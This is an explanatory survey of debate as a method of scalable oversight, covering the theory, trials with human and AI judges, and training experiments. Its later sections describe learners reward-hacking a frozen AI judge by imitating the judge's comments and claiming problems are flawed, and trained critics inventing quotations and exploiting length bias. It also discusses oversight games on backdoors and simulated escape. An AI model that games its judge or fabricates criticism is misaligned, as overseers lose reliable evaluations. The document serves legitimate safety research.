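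Recchia's second experiment shows that access to sources is not always enough, since people who could search the internet still did no better than the AI. The answer to a question about a 5,000-word story is somewhere in the story, but a non-expert with a question about surgery or contract law may not know which source has the answer, or may misunderstand it.

Every trial also needed correct answers to score the results, and these came from exam keys, experts or more careful raters. The AI outperformed the participants in most of the trials, but none tested people on questions that no human could answer.

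## Debate experiments with human judges

A person checking a single AI's answer has to think of the objections alone. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In a debate, a second AI has an incentive to point out the first one's mistakes.

### Why a false claim might be harder to defend

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on a game in which two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

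"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge only has to decide whether the passport can arrive in time, without comparing everything about Alaska and Bali. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has given up on Alaska.

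In the same way, a beginner who can't judge the opening moves of a Go game between two professionals can still tell which is stronger by counting the score at the end. Irving and colleagues show that, in theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in many board games. With a single AI, the same judge can settle only questions whose answers come with a proof that is quick to check.

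This result doesn't cover human judges, who make mistakes. Irving and colleagues worried in particular about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

The theory also gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the flaw in Alice's argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) examines *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know there is a flaw somewhere but neither can find it.

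Their example, which they credit to Barnes (2020), uses a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly. Alice claims it is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says none contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one range but has to guess which one to challenge. If he guesses wrong, Alice divides that range again, and the debate eventually reaches a single number that isn't a factor. The judge checks it correctly, and Alice wins with a false claim.

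In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob gives each subclaim a probability of being true, instead of having to choose one to attack. Alice must pick a probability that she thinks is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward proportional to the size of his error.

Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, in which case his estimate is off by 10 percentage points. If she uses the same trick in the next round, his estimate is off by about 1 point. Under the old rules she would have won about nine times in ten, but now she earns almost nothing.

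The drawback is that some sound arguments lose too. An honest Alice needs an argument whose conclusion survives small doubts about its parts. Formally, if each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance

ρ · ε

of being wrong, where a smaller ρ means a sturdier argument. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice argues that most studies do. To overturn her conclusion, a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. If her argument instead needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, a single error anywhere is enough to sink it, and ρ is 10.

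An honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument gets subdivided. With three subdivisions, that minimum is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10. Bob needs more computing power to protect himself as this reward shrinks, so fragile arguments take more computing power to debate even when they are correct.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a proof but no experiments. The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error, which three of the authors found and fixed. The proof assumes that human judgment is correct on the small question that ends the debate, which only trials with people can test.

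### Early trials and the hidden story

The first trials found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to answer a two-choice question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Some workers saw only the story. Others also saw quotations that hired writers had selected to support each answer, and a third group saw the writers' arguments as well. The quotations improved accuracy, but the arguments had no clear effect. Jain and colleagues later found much the same pattern among fact-checkers, who did better with search results and quotations than with two opposing cases.

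*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the arguments had failed because neither side could answer the other. The study added rebuttals and allowed five minutes per judgment. Its judges were the best 16 from a pilot group of 32. They chose the correct answer 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also had arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. The differences were not significant.

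The first clear success came in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), in which 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The debaters had the whole story, but the judge could see only their arguments and short quotations, which the software certified as genuine. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single debater argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

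Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The judge decided when to stop, and the scoring discouraged both overconfidence and delay:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally assigned to the correct answer, and t is the number of extra rounds. For a judge who had assigned it 80%, another round was worthwhile if it would raise that probability to about 83%.

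The judges' mistakes suggest that more skilled participants would make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater would do less often. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled consultant would do more effectively. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate and consultancy performed the same. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have been too weak at both arguing and deceiving for a difference to appear.

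Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found the predicted trend in debates between language models. AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Optimizing for persuasion helped consultants more when they were arguing for the wrong answer. Human judges also benefited from debate, and there too the debaters had a text that the judges could not see.

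Hiding the text from the judges probably explains much of the difference from the earlier trials. Parrish's judges could search the story themselves, and the comparison group already had the best quotations, so the debate could add only argument. Michael's judges began with almost no idea of the answer, and they learned something new from every genuine quotation. A consultant could also supply quotations, but only a debater had a reason to reveal the passage that the other side had left out.

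The trials also differed in other ways. Michael's debaters had more practice and could answer the judge's questions, and their debates lasted as long as the judge wanted. No trial changed only the judge's access to the text.

Irving and colleagues had recommended hiding information from the judge, so that the debaters' extra knowledge would stand in for superhuman ability. This substitute is convenient because a debater can settle a dispute by showing the judge the right sentence, but a system that reasons better than people may have no such sentence. Debate has therefore done best in experiments where the debaters' advantage was information they could show the judge.

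### Judges who start with a false belief

The science fiction stories Michael used also avoided the problem of prior beliefs, since nobody has strong opinions about a story they have never read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues studied this problem in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They had human and AI judges assess claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and compared judges who held mainstream views with judges who were skeptical of those views.

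Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a similar approach for subjects on which people have weaker opinions, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. They analyzed responses from 507 people, who each took part in one session. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, such as "supersonic aircraft exist" and "supersonic aircraft do not exist". They then answered a specific two-choice question, such as what US policy on supersonic flight was in the 1970s. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, most answered the specific question again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and neither had a hidden text to quote from.

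| Condition | People | Correct before | Correct after | Average confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57% → 73% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58% → 68% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53% → 57% |

The 16-point gain from debate was significant (p = 0.028), but it looks more impressive than it is because the judges' average started below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Carro and colleagues balanced the groups so that about half the judges held the false general belief, and they wrote the specific questions so that this belief would point to the wrong answer. Judges with the false belief began at 20%, and those with the true belief began at only 62%.

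Afterward, 53 of the 92 judges were right. Random guessing would do at least this well about 9% of the time, so the final accuracy alone is weak evidence that these judges could do better than chance. Judges with the false belief reached 44% accuracy, still below chance.

The changes of mind are better evidence. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only four switched the other way. Random switching would have produced some of this imbalance, because more people started out wrong. But it would have moved only about 13 or 14 of the 23 to the right answer, and would have produced a split this lopsided about 1% of the time. The debates therefore seem to have moved people in the right direction.

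In consultancy, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet average confidence rose by 16 points. A developer who saw only the confidence ratings would have preferred consultancy. It is less certain that debate produces better final verdicts. The two groups' final accuracies differ by 9 points, which could easily be chance in groups this small. The debate group also started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve.

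Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. In the last row of the table, people read a debate about one question and then answered another on the same topic. They scored 58.4%, which was not significantly above chance. This was close to the 57.6% for people who answered the question they had just read about, but the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the result neither establishes nor rules out transfer.

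The improvement in human judgment was larger than in Rahman's study, although Carro's judges had also begun from a lower accuracy.

### Juries of several judges

Irving and colleagues had suggested majority voting as one remedy for belief bias. To test it, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three after the experiment, from people who had read the same debate, and combined the members' separate verdicts.

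| How the group decided | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both gains were significant. Weighted voting gave the highest accuracy in the study, but its lead over a simple majority was only two groups out of 72. Majority voting among three judges who make independent mistakes would also produce roughly the same advantage over a single judge. If each judge is right 57.6% of the time, the majority is right about 61% of the time.

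When jurors share a false belief, each can be more likely to be wrong than right, and adding more jurors of the same kind then makes the majority vote less accurate. Groups in which most members began with a false belief were still right only 44% of the time after the debate and a weighted vote.

In a separate condition, small groups of people discussed the question for 3 to 10 minutes after reading the debate. This did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence rose by 5 points. For training, it may be more useful to discard uncertain verdicts than to discuss them. Among people who had read a debate, those whose confidence was at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. But they made up only 28% of the judges, so most of the labels would be discarded.

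### AI judges of the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges, most of which did not benefit. These are the results for six models that answered without instructions to hold any particular belief:

| AI judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
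| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these models probably knew the facts from their training data. A judge that is already right 85% of the time can learn little from a debate, and a clever case for the wrong answer can make it much less accurate. People knew much less about these subjects, so the comparison doesn't show that they judge arguments better. Even after the debate, people were far less accurate than nearly every model in the table.

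To make the comparison closer, the researchers instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further toward whichever belief it had. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro partly corrected itself, rising from 4% to 20% with the false belief. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them good reason. A model that kept the false belief may only have been following the first instruction.

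Discussion among AI judges tended to make them conform. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that disagreed with the other two abandoned a correct answer 26% of the time and a wrong answer 18% of the time. Panels of seven copies showed the same tendency. When the seven judges came from different models and had different personas, the pattern reversed, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy by itself.

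### Persuasive style

Judges can make errors because of their prior beliefs, and also because of how the debaters argue. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested the effect of debaters' style with 369 people, each of whom read one debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, either the side accusing the real culprit or the side accusing an innocent suspect used a persuasive style such as jargon or extra length.

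The style shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. Moving the style from one side to the other would shift verdicts by twice as much. If judges would split evenly when neither side used the style, a side would win about 59% of verdicts when it alone used the style and about 41% when only its opponent did.

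Liu and colleagues tested four styles, with estimated effects of between 7 and 11 points. None was significant alone, so the evidence supports an effect of persuasive style in general, not of any particular technique. The researchers had also screened the debates in advance, keeping only those where the style swayed at least one of six AI models toward the side using it and none the other way. Because they chose debates where the style seemed to work, an unselected set would probably show an effect smaller than 8.6 points. But training would also select for whatever works on the judge, so the screened figure may be more relevant for a developer.

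People who recognize the style may be less swayed by it. The 88 people who correctly identified the side using it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the stories in which it spoke first may have been easier.

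Those two figures average about half, the same as guessing. Liu's judges had not read the stories either, so hiding the text from judges doesn't guarantee that debate will work. Unlike Michael's judges, they could not ask questions or prolong the debate. The researchers had also chosen stories whose evidence allowed competing interpretations.

### What the verdicts would teach a learner

If the judges' mistakes are random, a developer who trains on debate verdicts can make up for low accuracy by collecting more verdicts. By the formula for random errors, a developer would need about twice as many verdicts from a judge who is right 84% of the time, as in Michael's debates, as from a perfect judge. If the judge is right 57.6% of the time, the developer would need about 43 times as many. With Carro's weighted juries, the developer would need about 11 times as many jury verdicts, or 32 times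 as many if each of the three jurors' verdicts is counted separately. Collecting that many verdicts is expensive, but the learner would still move toward true answers.

Liu's result is more worrying because mistakes that depend on style are systematic. As a rough illustration, if a true answer wins 57.6% of verdicts when both sides argue plainly, and a style used only by the other side lowers that share by 8.6 points, the true answer wins 49% and the reward no longer favors it. The two figures come from different subjects and different judges, so this calculation shows only that the effects are of similar size.

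Debate has a defense that ordinary ratings lack, because the honest side can use the style too. If both sides learned it, the effects might cancel, so that the verdict depended on the evidence, though the debates could become longer and harder to follow. Liu and colleagues gave the style to only one side at a time, so their experiment didn't test this. An opponent could also learn to point out the style, which would help if the judges who noticed it really did discount it.

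The two 2026 studies support using debate to correct a judge's mistakes, but not assuming that the winning side is right. Before rewarding a learner for winning, a developer would need to check a sample of verdicts against known answers and see whether the errors correlate with length, jargon or speaking order. Both studies used debaters that followed instructions and had never trained on the judges' verdicts, so neither measured how much a learner would exploit these weaknesses.

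## Debate experiments with weaker models as judges

Training a debater by reinforcement learning takes many thousands of verdicts, far more than people can supply quickly, so researchers often use a weaker language model as the judge instead of a person. They choose questions with known answers so they can tell when the judge is wrong, and they control the gap in ability between judge and debaters by choosing the model for each role.

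Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using about 5 million calls to language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. A judge that answers alone is a stricter baseline. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate beat this baseline for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. When the judge saw everything the debaters saw, as in mathematics and logic, the results were mixed. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B did worse. Hidden evidence had also mattered in the trials with people.

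Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen. A judge that heard only this AI, the consultant, was equally convinced by its right and wrong choices. This leaves J, the share of good outputs approved minus the share of bad outputs approved, close to zero, so training on such verdicts would mostly reinforce the answers the consultant already gives. In debate, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices but also more of the right ones.

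### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge that can see the whole problem. In their debates, one model writes a solution, and the same model, acting as critic, agrees or disagrees and explains why. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the model defends its own solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from example grids.

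They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct solutions and recognizing incorrect ones. Accuracy alone would overrate a judge that accepts every solution. In a follow-up article, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they calculate that such a judge would be 60.8% accurate on the puzzle solutions by Claude Opus 4.6 but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Score with consultancy | Score with debate |
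|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Debate raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings, while the differences in the last two could be due to chance. Part of the gain in the third pairing came from the wording of the judge's instructions. When the researchers stopped telling the judge to be skeptical, its consultancy score improved and debate's lead fell to 7 points.

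The judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. False acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points in the three successful pairings, while false rejections hardly changed. The accuracy figures in the follow-up suggest that these are percentage points of all solutions, so the share of wrong solutions accepted fell by more. Only about 26% of the solutions in the third pairing were wrong, so a fall of 7.3 points there would mean that the judge stopped accepting more than a quarter of the wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptances worse for training, because the learner learns from them that flawed work is acceptable, while false rejections only withhold a reward. In the simple model of rater error, however, both reduce J equally.

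The researchers propose that debate helps only when the critic offers a "usable advantage". The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Among the correct verdicts they reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had checked the solution in 82% of cases after consultancy but in only 31% after debate. The judges in the successful pairings checked in more than 90% of cases after debate.

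Both parts of the condition failed in the same two pairings, so this comparison can't show whether either part matters by itself. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. Changing the judge tests the first part more cleanly. When Qwen3.5-122B judged its own debates in place of the smaller Qwen3.5-35B, debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The debate score stayed at about 0.84, while the consultancy score rose to 0.805, because the larger judge could find more of the errors without help.

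The second part is more doubtful. Elasky and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-35B's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right but 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Problems that mislead the critic are probably harder, which may explain some of the drop. But the researchers suspect that the judges were largely accepting a better classifier's answers without scrutiny. If so, debate can bring a judge up to its critic's level but offers little protection when the critic is wrong.

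Nearly all of the benefit came from a single critique. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases whether it saw one critique or a full exchange of replies. Giving the judge more text was not enough by itself, since a second consultant with its own solution did not reliably help it on the programming problems.

The follow-up added three pairings on mathematics, and debate beat consultancy in two of them. In one of those two, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.746 with debate, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.750 when it only read the solution, so debate avoided the harm done by one-sided argument but gave no further benefit.

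One reader objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like an additional grader than a debater, and Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates were not adversarial. Nobody had trained the models to win either, so the results show how good the verdicts are before a learner starts to exploit them.

### Training against a judge that the learner overtakes

An earlier experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), had trained debaters, but it assigned them sides and hid a text from the judge. In August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported a test with neither feature. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a learner to solve competition mathematics problems. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

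The researchers used a frozen copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, so it could not learn from its mistakes. It could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The learner, a version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

In the version without a critic, the learner writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The learner's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favor. In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic, which reads the solution and argues against it before the vote. The critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes accept the solution, the model receives 0.75 as solver and 0.25 as critic, and it trains on both.

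Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The learner had learned to write what the judge would accept. It used an authoritative tone, claimed that problems were flawed, and inserted comments that imitated the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such imitation, and by 60%, almost all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and its verdicts correlated less and less with the truth.

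With a critic, that correlation held steady for much longer, and accuracy leveled off near its peak instead of falling.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues treat training on correct answers as the ceiling and calculate how much of the remaining gap debate closed:

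(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The 45% is a gain of only about 2 points, because the gap is small. The ceiling also comes from a single training run. If the true ceiling were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the same 2 points would be about two-thirds of the gap.

It matters more that accuracy stayed high, because a developer with no correct answers to check against could easily train far past the peak.

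Some of this stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate by a factor of four to keep debate training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. But accuracy leveled off about 40% of the way through training and then stayed level, which suggests that the critic did more than delay the decline.

Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to compare two solutions, the usual way to collect human feedback for a reward model, led to faster reward hacking than asking it to evaluate one. Making the learner write its solution in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and eventually made the hacking worse.

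The researchers also trained on a fifth of the problems and found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve problems did. They attribute this to the judge's weaknesses being much the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. If they are right, a few problems on which a learner can fool the judge could affect the learner's behavior on many others.

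In another test, they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. The learner exploited this judge sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy to nearly what the standard judge had achieved with one critique. Replies had added nothing in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, but those critics had never been trained to win. Against the weakened judge, the trained critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, so the solver had false claims to correct in its reply.

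### Critics that exploit the judge

A critic can hack the judge as well. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, the judge was biased toward length, and the critic won on almost every problem. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that accuracy collapsed. The theory of rater error would predict that collapse, since J is close to zero when the critic nearly always wins.

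The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing longer ones. But a critic may need more space to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

The word limit did not make the critic honest. After training, it picked at small faults and rarely conceded, whether its instructions were to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against every solution. It also used bold type and capital letters to insist that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Brown-Cohen and Kenton can accept a critic that lies, because a developer would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. But they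 find the hacking worrying, since any limit that prevents it may also keep real criticisms from the judge.

In a concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, the judge did worse. The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly. In longer debates, it would first call the solution correct and then attack it in the final statement, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver's accuracy kept rising, which is possible as long as J stays above zero. The problems were also easier, and the learner could solve most of them before training, so the experiment provides less evidence about a learner that moves well beyond its starting ability.

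It is unclear how much training the critic needs. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, a frozen critic was no better than none. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a different result when it imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and favoring those that did best with the judge. On some programming problems, this selection lowered accuracy when the judge saw only the solution. Adding an ordinary critic prevented the decline, but selecting the most effective critiques brought no measurable gain beyond that. The main tests covered only 28 questions, and the selection was mild compared with a full training run. The group suggests that a trained critic may matter only after the solver has learned to get past an untrained one.

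More elaborate rules may not remove these problems. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on prover-estimator debate, the version designed to deal with flaws that neither debater can find. They report misaligned incentives, even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### Wider gaps between judge and debaters

The gap in DeepMind's experiment was modest: the judge could solve 67% of the problems and the learner reached 75%. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated what would happen with wider gaps. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or correctly judge another AI. They then gave each model an Elo rating for each role, like those used to rank chess players. The gap between two ratings determines the chance of winning, by the same kind of formula that turns reward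 scores into preferences. An overseer that trails by 400 points wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena. In debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters, which is encouraging. But in all four games, the estimated chance of successful oversight generally fell as the gap in general ability widened. These are the estimates for a 400-point gap:

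| Game | Estimated chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping a simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate's lead means little, because a judge that guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. The estimates also assume the best possible chain of overseers, in which each model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each succeed 80% of the time would all succeed only about 51% of the time.

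The exact percentages are uncertain. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart on Chatbot Arena, so the figures for a 400-point gap come from extending fitted lines beyond the gaps the researchers observed. The debates used only 20 questions from each dataset, and the players followed instructions instead of training to win.

### What an AI judge can stand in for

A frozen model is a reasonable stand-in for a teacher whose weaknesses stay the same while the learner improves. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a learner trained hard against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find that source's flaws unless something counteracts this. Their argument applies to both human and model judges.

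The AI judges' particular weaknesses are less likely to carry over to people. A person would hardly mistake a comment inside a solution for their own verdict, and might start to ignore a critic that called every solution catastrophic. But no person could read thousands of solutions with the same care each time. In Carro's experiment, debate improved people's judgments but did little for most AI judges, so results from an AI judge may understate or overstate how well people would judge.

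The judges also had more in common with the debaters than a person would. The judge and debaters came from the same company in every pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested, and in DeepMind's experiments. Models from the same company may follow one another's reasoning unusually well but miss the same errors. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a gap between people and superhuman AI could lead to different kinds of failure. They also expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to detect on subjective questions than in mathematics.

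AI models may judge debates in practice, rather than only standing in for human judges in experiments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current models to judge the next generation, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too many for people to assess quickly. People would instead design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules. DeepMind's experiment would then be a small version of the real process. But its researchers could see that accuracy was falling only because they had the correct answers, which people auditing open-ended work would often lack.
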